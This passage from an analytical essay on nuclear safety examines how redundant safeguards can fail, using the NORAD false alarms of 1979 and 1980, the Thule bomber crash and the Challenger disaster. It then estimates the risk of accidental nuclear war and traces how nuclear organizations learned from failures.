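If engines were far less reliable than real ones, two could be safer than one but three more dangerous than one, because each engine adds another chance of a destructive failure. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it decided that its 777 would be safer with two engines than with three or more. Similarly, a plant that hires more guards is more likely to hire one who would help attackers, which is the equivalent of a destructive engine failure.

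Safety devices can themselves be dangerous. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, part of a safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant to the core.

### People who rely on one another

People can slack off when they know someone else is there as a backup, which Sagan calls social shirking. He thought engineers had overlooked it because they took their theory of redundancy from machines such as engines, which can't react to having a backup this way.

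If an inspector working alone misses one error in ten, two equally careful inspectors working independently would together miss one in a hundred. But if each relaxes because of the other and misses three in ten, together they will miss nine in a hundred, hardly better than one careful inspector. Social shirking can therefore easily waste most of a safeguard's value, but it makes two inspectors worse than one only if each misses more than three times as many errors as an inspector working alone.

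Something similar may have happened on 3 June 1980. After NORAD had judged the data false, the conference continued for another quarter of an hour and rose to a higher level. Pavel Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, finds no reasonable explanation for this. He suspects that the officers followed their checklists over their own judgement, since no checklist had an entry for equipment that nobody trusted. Four posts were on the line, so each could also have left it to another to end the call, but there is no direct evidence of this.

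Sagan's third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people offset a safety improvement by taking more risks. He cites research that found child-proof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents stopped locking the bottles away.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launching in very cold weather in January 1986. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. Engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, worried that the cold would slow the first seal. Four senior managers at the company at first supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, which the cold had stiffened along with the first.

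Others explained the decision differently. The official inquiry stressed pressure to launch on schedule, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan thought NASA had gradually come to accept risky operations as normal. Sagan's explanation is compatible with both, because a manager under pressure has more reason to find a backup reassuring. The second seal clearly played some part, since one of the managers later described relying on it.

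The nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, adds his own arguments to Sagan's about how extra guards can backfire. For example, guards might stop believing they are valued members of a team. He cites interviews with guards and other information suggesting that the effects he describes occurred at some American plants after 2001. But he points out that his arguments and Sagan's show only that plants should think carefully about the number of guards. More guards might still make a plant much safer. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained more guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-cause failure. The simulation shows that these effects can follow from its assumptions, but not how common they are at real plants.

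### Acting on any sensor or on all of them

A sensor can report an attack that is not happening or miss one that is. Adding a second sensor can reduce either kind of error, but usually increases the other. Which error it reduces depends on the rule for combining the two sensors' reports.

Suppose that in a given period each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting a false attack, and that it would miss a real attack 1 time in 100. If the errors are independent, the rules compare as follows:

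| Rule | False alarm | Missed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either of two sensors reports an attack | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Act only if both report an attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Act if at least two of three report an attack | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 3,400 |

The 1 in 50 figure comes from 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199. Designers often like to require two reports out of three because this produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed detections than a single sensor, but it needs a third source that is as good as the other two and independent of them.

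Until the summer of 1980, SAC followed something close to the first rule when it sent crews to their bombers. NORAD's processed data gave SAC another chance to notice an attack that the direct lines had missed, but also added a source of false alarms. A change in July 1980 moved SAC towards the second rule by requiring supporting evidence for what appeared on NORAD's screen.

The best rule depends on what the organization will do with the answer. Starting an engine does little harm and can be reversed, so it can make sense on weak evidence. Launching a missile does great harm and can't be reversed, so it should require much stronger evidence. An organization can follow both rules at once, as long as the early steps don't automatically lead to the later ones.

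### The line check

NORAD's continuous line check guarded against missed attacks, but it had the format of an attack warning, so an error could turn it into a false warning. Podvig describes it as a clever feature that introduced a new point of failure.

Sending the message so often increased the danger, because a fault too rare to matter in an occasional message could then cause a false alarm. Even if NORAD sent only one message a second, it would have sent more than 31 million a year, and each could look like an attack if the equipment changed a digit.

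This fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity. A test of the telephone lines and a count of Soviet missiles have little to do with each other, but their shared format connected them, and nobody noticed the connection until the chip failed.

This case is weaker evidence against redundancy in general, because the new message format removed the danger and kept nearly all the benefit. NORAD lost only the continuous proof that a message in the attack format could get through.

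### The bomber over Thule

The early-warning radar at Thule, in north-west Greenland, was there to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic, which made it a likely first target. If it went silent, SAC would have to work out whether the Soviets had attacked it or its communications had broken down.

SAC faced this problem on the night of 24 November 1961, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. SAC's headquarters lost all communication with NORAD, which also cut it off from the early-warning radars. The links used several routes, including commercial telephone circuits, and were supposed to be independent. SAC alerted all its bases in the United States, and bomber crews started their engines.

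SAC believed the routes were independent, which made the breakdown look more like an attack, but all of them passed through one relay station. If three independent links each fail once in 100 uses, all three will fail together once in a million, and an attack may seem a better explanation than coincidence. If the links share a station, one ordinary fault there can cut all three. A hidden common cause can therefore defeat a safeguard and also mislead people about what its failure means.

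A B-52 bomber was flying near Thule that night. SAC radioed the crew, who contacted the radar station and helped confirm that there was no attack. The aircraft was a good safeguard because it did not depend on the relay station.

SAC kept a B-52 over Thule 24 hours a day, according to *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013), an article on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted. Hans Kristensen's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* describes these flights, code-named Hard Head, as an addition to the regular patrols that kept up to twelve nuclear-armed bombers in the air. The aircraft over Thule also carried nuclear bombs, usually four, although it did not need them to watch a radar.

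On 21 January 1968, hot air from the heating system ignited seat cushions on one of these flights. The captain asked Thule for an emergency landing, but smoke soon filled the cockpit and the electrical power failed. The crew ejected once they were over the lights of the base, and one of the seven men died. The bomber continued north, turned around and crashed on the sea ice about seven and a half miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its four bombs detonated and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion.

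In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan considered what would have happened if the bomber had hit the radar. NORAD would have lost contact with the station and the aircraft at the same time, as it would have expected in a surprise attack on Thule with conventional weapons. Its only remaining way to learn the truth would have been an unreliable undersea cable. SAC had put the bomber directly above the radar as a check on it, so one accident could have disabled both.

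The actual crash differed from this scenario because the captain had reported the fire to the base 17 minutes before impact, and the radar was undamaged. Even if the radar had gone silent, officers would have looked for other signs of an attack. But nobody was steering the bomber in its last minutes, so where it fell was largely luck. The same accident during a crisis, with no radio call beforehand, would have been much harder to interpret.

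Sagan also found that SAC had not told civilian officials about the monitoring mission. Unredacted notes that senior defense officials had been trying for years to end the airborne alert. When they reviewed it, they did not know that one of the bombers was also being used for monitoring, so they could not consider the danger this posed.

The day after the crash, SAC ordered the nuclear weapons off its airborne alert aircraft but kept the monitoring. Kristensen writes that by the end of 1969 the Thule monitor's route avoided Greenland's airspace. SAC thus kept the useful part of the safeguard and removed most of its hazards, since the plane no longer carried bombs or flew over the radar. A satellite link set up in 1974 gave the base another means of communication.

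### Planning to launch under attack

Launch under attack means firing land-based missiles after the warning system reports an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. The plan is meant as a safeguard, because the Soviet Union would gain little by attacking American silos it expected to be empty. Blair, the former launch officer, argued that preparing for such a launch took time away from the checks that protected against a false alarm.

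A missile's flight took 30 minutes or less. In that time, the sensors had to detect the attack, NORAD had to assess it, a conference had to reach the president, the president had to decide, and the crews had to receive and carry out the order. An organization that plans to finish all this in time has to practise for speed, and any minute it reserves for the launch can't be used for checking. Blair, quoted by Borrie, wrote that the requirements for quick use and for safety "clashed, especially in crisis circumstances".

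*Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how long American leaders would have to decide under this plan. They would have between 8 and 22.5 minutes in an attack by land-based missiles, most likely about 15. In an attack from submarines, they would have at most 2.5 minutes and most likely none. These figures are model inputs based on earlier estimates, so they are only a rough guide. But on 3 June 1980, NORAD needed about 15 minutes to judge the data false.

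Blair was also concerned about how NORAD combined its evidence. Barrett and colleagues quote him as saying that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (here, intelligence about whether an attack was likely), and that positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence.

In peacetime, the intelligence was negative, so both kinds of sensor had to report an attack. In a crisis, it might stay positive for weeks, and one sensor would then be enough. With the error rates assumed above, the chance of a false alarm would rise about two hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50. The rule would still formally require two sources out of three, but one of them, the intelligence, would not show whether missiles were in the air at that moment.

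NORAD also worried about sabotage. Blair wrote that in a crisis, it would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a positive sign of attack. NORAD could then have mistaken an accident like the one Sagan imagined at Thule for confirmation of an attack.

A long crisis would give such errors many opportunities. Barrett and colleagues report between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, evidently excluding routine ones. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces stayed on heightened alert for 30 days. At those rates, a crisis of the same length would bring about 4 to 21 conferences. Officers would settle most of them within a few minutes, but under much greater pressure.

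Linking warnings to alerts caused trouble even in peacetime. Officers could not examine a warning in a threat assessment conference without also responding to it, as when an aircraft took off in the Pacific on 3 June 1980.

A commentary on the defence site Warrior Maven rejects the idea that the United States depends on a quick launch. Citing former senior nuclear officers, it argues that American forces are built to ride out an attack and that two kinds of sensor must confirm any warning. This is a good argument against the claim that one false alarm could easily have led to a launch, but a weaker one against Blair, because the commentary accepts that the president might consider launching under attack in an extreme case. Keeping even that option open requires the military to prepare for a decision within minutes.

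### What exposed the false alarms

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 are also the best evidence for redundancy. Officers rejected them largely because the sensors showed nothing. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes this for the November 1979 alarm. Hart and Goldwater called detection by two different physical effects "a fundamental and critical design feature" of the system.

If two independent sensors detect nothing, that is strong evidence that no attack is under way. If each would miss a real attack once in 100 times, both would miss it once in 10,000. Even if a tenth of each sensor's misses had a cause that affected both, both would miss about one attack in 925. Few natural events can cause both an infrared satellite and a radar to give a false alarm or miss an attack. The moon caused a false alarm on the Greenland radar in 1960, according to the National Security Archive, but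 it does not give off heat like a rocket launch.

The four alarms of 1979 and 1980 tested the separate data routes more than the use of sensors that detect different physical effects. The false numbers came from NORAD's computers and communication equipment, not from the sensors. Even one kind of sensor would therefore have contradicted the screens if its data had reached the other posts by a line that bypassed NORAD. Using different physical effects matters more when something real deceives a sensor, as probably happened to the radar in Oregon in October 1979.

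Recognising a false alarm also depended on other sensors not detecting something unrelated at the same time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that the November 1979 alarm would have been much more serious if communications had been down or the radars had detected unrelated launches. NORAD held 69 conferences on possible threats in the first half of 1980. If they had come at random, a rough calculation puts the chance of one starting during the 32-minute alarm on 3 June at a little under 1 in 100. The chance might be higher in a crisis, because both sides may move forces and test missiles more often. Officers would also be more likely to believe the warning. In November 1979, relations were calm enough for them to be sceptical from the start.

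SAC acted on a bad display twice in June 1980, even though the sensors were good. It already had the redundancy it needed, but its procedures did not require the duty officer to use it until the new rule in July.

### When another safeguard helps

A useful way to judge a proposed safeguard is to ask whether the failure it is meant to catch could also disable or deceive it. The examples from the warning system give different answers:

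| Safeguard | Protects against | Does not protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Second computer of the same design | A broken part in the first | A software error that both share |
| Backup with different hardware and software | Most faults in the main computer | False data from a sensor or a test |
| Direct line from a sensor to SAC | Errors in NORAD's computers and messages | An event that deceives the sensor |
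| Second kind of sensor | An event that deceives only the first kind | Errors in a computer that handles the data from both |
| Second officer at the same screen | A mistake by the first officer | False data on the screen |

Every entry in the table is useful, and a system may need all of them, but it is a mistake to count them as equivalent. Four officers who read the same message from NORAD have only one source of information among them, fewer than a single officer with both a satellite display and a radar display.

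The line check and the Thule bomber were both useful safeguards, and once the military saw the danger in each, it found a way to keep most of the benefit. It might have seen the danger earlier if someone had asked what a failure of the safeguard would look like to the people relying on it. A corrupted line check looked like an attack, and a bomber crashing into the radar might have too. A safeguard whose failures can't be mistaken for an attack is safer, even if it fails more often.

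People also need time to compare sources and a clear rule for what to do when the sources disagree. Without these, a second source may only add confusion. Someone also has to use the safeguard. NORAD began using its backup computer only after the second alarm of June 1980.

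## What decades without an accidental nuclear war can show

No false alarm has led to the launch of a nuclear weapon. Officials have treated this as evidence that the safeguards work, as Hart and Goldwater did when they wrote that the total system had worked properly in June 1980. It is some evidence, but its strength depends on how many real tests the safeguards have had and whether those tests resembled the situation people fear.

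### Counting the trials

Statisticians have a standard way to handle a failure that has never happened. Suppose each event has the same chance p of ending in disaster, whatever happened in the others. The chance that n events all end safely is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

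For large n this is close to 3/n.

| Record without a disaster | n | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment conferences, 1979 and 1980 | 4 | 53 percent per conference |
| Conferences on a possible threat, January 1979 to June 1980 | 147 | 2 percent per conference |
| Conferences of the same kind, 1977 to 1983 | 999 | 0.3 percent per conference |
| Years from 1975 to 2012 | 37 | 8 percent a year |
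| Years from 1960 to 2026 | 66 | 4.4 percent a year |

The third row is the sum of annual figures used in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), which also calculates the bound for 37 years.

Four harmless threat assessment conferences are too few to rule out that half of all such conferences would end in war, though nobody thinks the risk is that high. Even the 2 percent bound is loose. NORAD was holding about 98 conferences on possible threats a year, so a 2 percent chance of war at each would have meant about two accidental wars a year. Counting years instead of conferences gives a tighter bound, but it would take about 3,000 years without a war to bring it down to 1 in 1,000 a year.

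Sixty-six years without an accidental nuclear war is enough to rule out a very dangerous system, but not to tell a moderately dangerous one from a safe one. A system with a 1 in 10 chance of causing a war each year would get through 66 years without one less than once in a thousand times. With a 1 in 100 chance each year, it would do so 52 percent of the time, and with a 1 in 10,000 chance, 99 percent of the time. The record therefore favours the 1 in 10,000 figure over the 1 in 100 figure by less than two to one, which should only slightly change the view of anyone who had reasons to believe the higher figure.

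### Why the events were neither independent nor alike

These calculations wrongly assume that each false alarm was an independent trial with the same chance of leading to war. The alarms of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980 came from one faulty part, passed through the same unchecked lines and reached the same officers, so they are closer to one trial than to three.

The four threat assessment conferences also tested responses to different events: a doubtful radar track, test data, a real Soviet exercise, and a warning that officers had already rejected. None brought in the president, and the United States had never held a missile attack conference by the time Barrett and colleagues wrote. The American record contains no trials of the most important step, which is whether a president would order a launch after a confident but mistaken warning.

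Calm periods are a particularly poor guide to crises. Since 1960, American forces have spent 30 days on the heightened alert of the Cuban missile crisis, or about one day in 800. At the average rate of 1977 to 1983, 30 days would bring about 12 conferences on possible threats. If each were a false alarm with a 1 in 20 chance of causing a war, all 12 would still end safely 54 percent of the time. Hundreds of harmless alarms in quiet years would not change that figure, since officers in those years can dismiss a warning partly because nobody has a reason to attack.

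The quiet years show that crews and command posts could sort out many ambiguous signals every week without losing control. That achievement would count for more if officers used the same standard of evidence in a crisis, but by Blair's account of NORAD's rules, they would have needed less evidence then.

### Calculating the risk from its parts

Because an accidental nuclear war has never happened, analysts break it into steps whose frequency they can estimate. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman recommends this approach, which engineers use for nuclear power and spaceflight, but warns that it is difficult to apply to nuclear deterrence.

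Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled what happens between an alarm and a launch, using NORAD's figures on false alarms. They concluded that a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. This estimate assumes that both sides would adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing before the first warheads land, so it is not a 50 percent chance of war. Barrett and colleagues also point out that Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises happen.

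A false alarm becomes dangerous if officers haven't resolved it before leaders must decide. Barrett and colleagues adapted this part of the older model. If resolving an alarm takes y minutes on average and leaders must decide within w minutes, the share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−w/y). In their supplement, the most likely value of y is 3.5 minutes. The table applies that value to a 30-day crisis with 12 conferences.

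| Time before leaders must decide | Share of alarms still unresolved | Chance of at least one in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes, typical for land-based missiles | 0.3 percent | about 4 percent |
| 10 minutes | 6 percent | about 50 percent |
| 3 minutes, typical for submarine missiles | 42 percent | over 99 percent |

The times in the first and last rows are close to Barrett and colleagues' central values for an American president willing to act on one type of sensor. A few minutes more or less could produce almost any answer, so Wallace and colleagues' 50 percent figure depends heavily on what missiles the alarm appears to show.

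The formula may also underestimate how long some alarms stay unresolved. It implies that an alarm still unresolved after ten minutes is as likely to be settled in the next minute as an alarm that has just begun. In practice, the older alarm is probably harder to resolve. Barrett and colleagues list this assumption among those that need checking against data.

Their own model estimates the yearly chance of an accidental war between the United States and Russia. They multiply the rate of serious false alarms by the chance that an alarm reaches the top level and the chance that leaders then respond with a launch. They do this separately for calm periods and crises and add the results. Because most inputs are uncertain, they repeat the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing values for those inputs at random from plausible ranges.

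For the chance of a crisis, they used a range from zero to 6 percent a year, with 2 percent as the most likely value. That value counts the Cuban missile crisis as the only one in 50 years. Each crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days. The results were:

| Annual chance of accidental war | If leaders might believe a false alarm in calm times | If they would believe one only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
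| Mean | 2 percent | 1 percent |
| Median | 0.9 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 90 percent interval | 0.02 to 7 percent | 0.001 to 5 percent |

The upper end of the first interval is 350 times the lower end, and in the second column the ratio is 5,000. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and overall trends than to particular values. The inputs that contributed most to the spread were the decision time, the number of threat assessment conferences, the chance that an alarm seems to come from a submarine, and the chance that leaders would launch.

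### How the missing data shape the estimates

Some of these inputs are based on one case or none. For an event that has never happened in n opportunities, Barrett and colleagues first assume that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then adjust for the n harmless cases. The average estimate is 1/(n + 2). They found one case in which leaders received a mistaken top-level warning in calm times, so their average estimate of the probability that leaders would launch after such a warning is one in three. They found no such case during a crisis, so the estimate for a crisis is one in two.

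Their single case is Russia's detection of a Norwegian research rocket in January 1995. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his command terminal, the "nuclear suitcase", to consult the military. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, doubts this. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed Yeltsin's claim, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to him the day after the launch. If Podvig is right, the alarm never reached the stage required to count as a case in the model, and the number of cases falls from one to zero. The formula would then raise the estimated chance of a launch from a third to a half, even though Podvig's account is more reassuring than Yeltsin's.

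The false alarm rates have a similar effect. In the model, fewer threat assessment conferences also mean fewer harmless ones to count as evidence, so the estimated chance that any one of them escalates goes up. After sixty conferences without an escalation, the average estimate for the next is 1 in 62, and after thirty it is 1 in 32. Multiplying each estimate by its number of conferences gives almost the same total. Barrett and colleagues noticed that cutting the alarm rate reduced the estimated risk less than one would expect, and gave this as the main reason.

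The counts of threat assessment conferences may be too low. They show either zero or two for each year from 1977 to 1983, but Odom told Brzezinski in June 1978 that the PARCS alarm had set off the third conference of that year.

Podvig's account also undermines the assumption that Soviet procedures resembled American ones. For most of the Cold War, he writes, Soviet planners did not intend to fire on warning. After a credible alarm, the leaders could send a preliminary command that opened the channels for a launch order, but the General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. A false alarm doesn't produce explosions, so this procedure stopped it at a point where the American plan for launch under attack would have required a decision. The model therefore probably overstates the Soviet part of the risk for those years. It may fit Russia better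 now, since Russia's 2020 doctrine mentions reliable data on a missile launch as grounds for using nuclear weapons, though Podvig thinks this may be partly a bluff.

Other estimates come out near 1 percent a year. Barrett and colleagues cite Hellman's earlier estimate of about 1 percent from all causes. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, and put the chance of nuclear war at more than 50 percent over 66 years, which is also slightly more than 1 percent a year. He included crises and conventional wars that turn nuclear. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman and all the estimates use the same few incidents.

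The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median estimate for the first column would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. If both took their forces off alert half the time, it would fall to 0.5 percent. These comparisons depend on the model too, but many of its errors affect both estimates equally.

### Why people disagree about a near miss

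With so few cases, much depends on how people interpret each one. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, discusses this problem in organizations that must learn about rare events. One example is a pilot who narrowly avoids a collision. The airline can take this as evidence of danger, because two aircraft came too close, or of safety, because the pilot avoided the other plane. Both readings are correct, and the event alone does not settle which deserves more weight.

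March and colleagues suggested two ways to learn more from a small sample. An organization can study each event in more detail and from several points of view, as the engineers did when they found bad wiring and weak power supplies while looking for the chip. It can also imagine how the event might have gone otherwise and treat the actual outcome as one draw from many possible outcomes, as Sagan did when he imagined the bomber hitting the radar at Thule. But people can make imagined histories end as they like. March and colleagues also warned that members of an organization may all come to share a wrong interpretation.

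In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses. They asked participants, including NASA staff, to rate a project manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the outcome varied. In one version the mission succeeded, in another the craft was lost, and in a third a design flaw caused trouble but the craft survived only because of where the sun happened to be. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and much lower after the loss.

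Another experiment put participants in charge of a Mars rover when a severe storm was forecast. They knew driving through such a storm carried a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. Half also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen reported in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011) that about three-quarters of this group chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of the others.

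Feeling safer after surviving a risk can be reasonable. If you don't know how dangerous a storm is, each one you survive is a reason to lower your estimate, just as Barrett and colleagues lowered theirs for each harmless alarm. But the participants had been told the risk, and both groups accepted the 40 percent figure. The group that knew about the earlier storms was more comfortable with that risk.

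Later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people who read about a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards. The effect weakened or reversed when the story drew attention to how close the disaster had come, for example by mentioning a tree that had crushed a neighbour's car.

In his 1979 covering note, Brzezinski described the false alarm to Carter as a success that had vindicated the warning system. Shulman treated it as a near disaster when he complained about complacency, but his complaint may never have left the State Department. The experiments, which tested individuals with imaginary stakes, predict less action than followed this alarm. The Air Force quickly paid for a $16 million test facility after November 1979, which suggests that officials did not see the alarm only as a success. Publicity may have helped, since newspapers and a foreign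 leader were describing the same alarm as a near disaster.

### Luck or good safeguards

Scholars who study nuclear close calls are divided in the same way. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) examined thirteen cases of near use, including the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980. It concluded that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, answered in *On the Brink—Really?* (2017). He reviewed 25 crises and 12 technical incidents and found that most came much less close to nuclear use than people say. In his view, cautious leaders and effective controls are enough to explain why no one has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Gavin's *How Dangerous?* (2020) is similarly sceptical of alarm and says the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban missile crisis.

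Benoît Pelopidas, who worked on the Chatham House study, objects to crediting every good outcome to good control. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, he argues that overconfidence in the controllability of nuclear weapons is dangerous, and that people have failed to learn from past crises. He uses "luck" to mean whatever contributed to the outcome without anyone controlling it. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, said that luck had prevented nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

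The best-known case, the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, supports Tertrais more than the popular account suggests. A satellite system reported several missiles from the United States, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm false. Inter Press Service (2026), in its report on a meeting about close calls held alongside the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, still lists this among the moments when human intervention or sheer luck averted a nuclear war.

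In Podvig's reconstruction, Petrov was one link in a long chain. The alarm had apparently gone automatically to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly. Petrov's report helped the officers there recognize it as false, but they would probably have rejected it anyway. There is no evidence that they considered acting on it, and the most they could have done was ask the leaders for the preliminary command.

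Podvig describes a technical fault in the mid-1970s that sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognized the order as a mistake. If doubt is that common, it's misleading to call one officer's doubt luck. But Podvig attributes much of the doubt to the equipment's poor reputation, which led operators to expect it to fail. A more reliable warning system would produce fewer false alarms, and operators might be more likely to believe each one.

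The two sides often answer different questions. Tertrais asks how many barriers were left when an alarm ended, while Pelopidas asks why barriers held. On 3 June 1980, several barriers remained. The sensors that contradicted the warning were there by design, but the chip produced senseless numbers that differed from post to post only by chance. A fault that sent the same plausible number to every post would have removed both clues. Officers would still have had the sensors, so this fault would probably not have started a war either, but they would have had less evidence that it was a fault.

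The Chatham House account fits the American alarms less well in one respect, because SAC's duty officer followed his instructions when he sounded the klaxon and nobody had to break a rule to stop the alarm from going further. The case for luck in 1979 and 1980 is mainly that none of the alarms came during an acute military crisis or coincided with a real launch.

Closer study of each incident would help, but it's unlikely to end the dispute. Chatham House (2022) notes that scholars disagree about what counts as a near miss. The same argument began within days of the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. President Trump said he had stopped a nuclear war, while Indian officials said the conflict had stayed conventional throughout. Researchers at the Nautilus Institute and the Carnegie Endowment have since compared five Indian-Pakistani crises. According to the Nautilus Institute's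 *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century*, their work suggests that nuclear signalling may now differ from Cold War signalling, which would make the old close calls a weaker guide.

Some analysts ask people for probabilities directly. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that compared skilled forecasters with nuclear experts, partly to measure how far they disagree. Such a study can show how uncertain informed people are, but it can't add to the historical evidence, because forecasters work from the same history as everyone else.

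That history is also incomplete. Bennett points out that secrecy leaves the list of known close calls biased and too short, so a better list could at least set a minimum for the risk. Podvig concludes that the Soviet and Russian record can't show whether the institutions learned from their false alarms, because there is no systematic account of them. The American figures are better, but the series Barrett and colleagues used stops in 1983. They think more recent reports may be lacking mainly because NORAD decided in the mid-1980s to stop releasing its false alarm rates.

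## Conditions under which nuclear organizations learned

Some nuclear organizations changed after a failure, although Sagan's obstacles would lead us to expect little real change. The changes took anywhere from one day to more than fifteen years. Comparing these organizations suggests which conditions helped them change, and to what extent the missile warning system had those conditions.

### Bombers and bombs

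SAC took the nuclear weapons off its airborne alert flights the day after the Thule crash of January 1968. The crash settled an existing argument over these flights. The fix was also simple, because SAC only had to stop a practice and could give the order itself. No accident with an American nuclear weapon scattered plutonium in the next 22 years, according to *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee report by a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell.

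Making the weapons themselves safer took much longer. Less than two months after the crash, the Pentagon set a limit of 1 in a million on the chance that a warhead would explode prematurely in an accident. In 1972 engineers at the Sandia laboratory developed a system that could meet it. They enclosed the parts that set off the warhead in a barrier against stray electricity, which could get through only by way of two switches called strong links. One strong link closes when it receives a code from the operator, and the other when the weapon moves as it would on its way to a target. Tests suggested that each would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidents, so if they failed independently, both would fail in fewer than 1 in a million.

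A fierce fire might destroy both strong links at once, so Sandia's engineers added a weak link. This part breaks at a lower temperature than the strong links, and the warhead cannot explode without it. It protects against a fire that would destroy every strong link, which a third strong link would not have done.

The first bomb with this system entered service in 1977, but the military did not begin modifying its older weapons until 1984. In 1985, a presidential task group found the delay "distressing." By the start of 1990, 52 percent of American weapons had the system, and only 25 percent had a newer explosive that was much less likely to detonate in a crash.

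The SRAM-A, a short-range missile on SAC's alert bombers, caused the most concern. From 1974 on, there were repeated warnings that a fire during an engine-start drill might scatter its plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. SAC's crews started their engines for false alarms twice in June 1980, which was more dangerous than it looked if their aircraft carried SRAM-As.

Sagan names two Sandia engineers, Bob Peurifoy and Stan Spray, among those who fought for the changes. In *On the Brink*, his American Scholar review of Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, he writes that senior Air Force civilians and officers often opposed the changes because they feared a loss of readiness. Drell's panel put more of the blame on budgets and committees. Building new weapons took priority over improving old ones, and the military kept unsafe weapons while it waited for replacements. The service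 that used a weapon also chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and most members usually reported to that service.

The safer explosive had a military disadvantage because it has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the older kind. When the Navy chose a warhead for its Trident II missile in 1983, it kept the older explosive. The safer one would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, making the warheads less powerful, or giving up perhaps a tenth of the missile's range.

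The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reports that Energy Department officials told a Senate committee in May 1990 that all the weapons were safe, but that testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut them. Public disclosure led the secretary of defense to take the SRAM-A off alert the next month, after sixteen years of internal warnings had failed to do so. Recent three-dimensional computer simulations also helped by showing that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than anyone had believed.

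Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* pointed out at the time that the weapons had a perfect nuclear safety record after 45 years, but the record had been just as perfect while officials were underestimating the risk. Not all of the later improvement is evidence of learning. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* credits weapon retirements, among other things, with resolving most of the Drell panel's concerns, and many weapons would have been retired anyway when the Cold War ended.

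### The nuclear industry inspects itself

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set its own safety standards and share what its plants learned. In December 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Carroll (2004) points out in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* that they also hoped to forestall further regulation.

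INPO inspects every plant about once every two years. In 2010, that meant 104 reactors at 66 sites, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO examines management as well as equipment and grades each plant. It shares the results within the industry but keeps them from the public so that staff will speak freely. Chief executives must attend a meeting on the evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants answer for them in front of their peers (Claims Journal, 2010). If a plant's managers resist, INPO can take the matter to the chief executive. It helped get the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania replaced.

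Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, treats this as a surprising success for self-regulation. As his title suggests, competitors put up with it because an accident at one company's plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Each therefore had an interest in how well the worst one was run.

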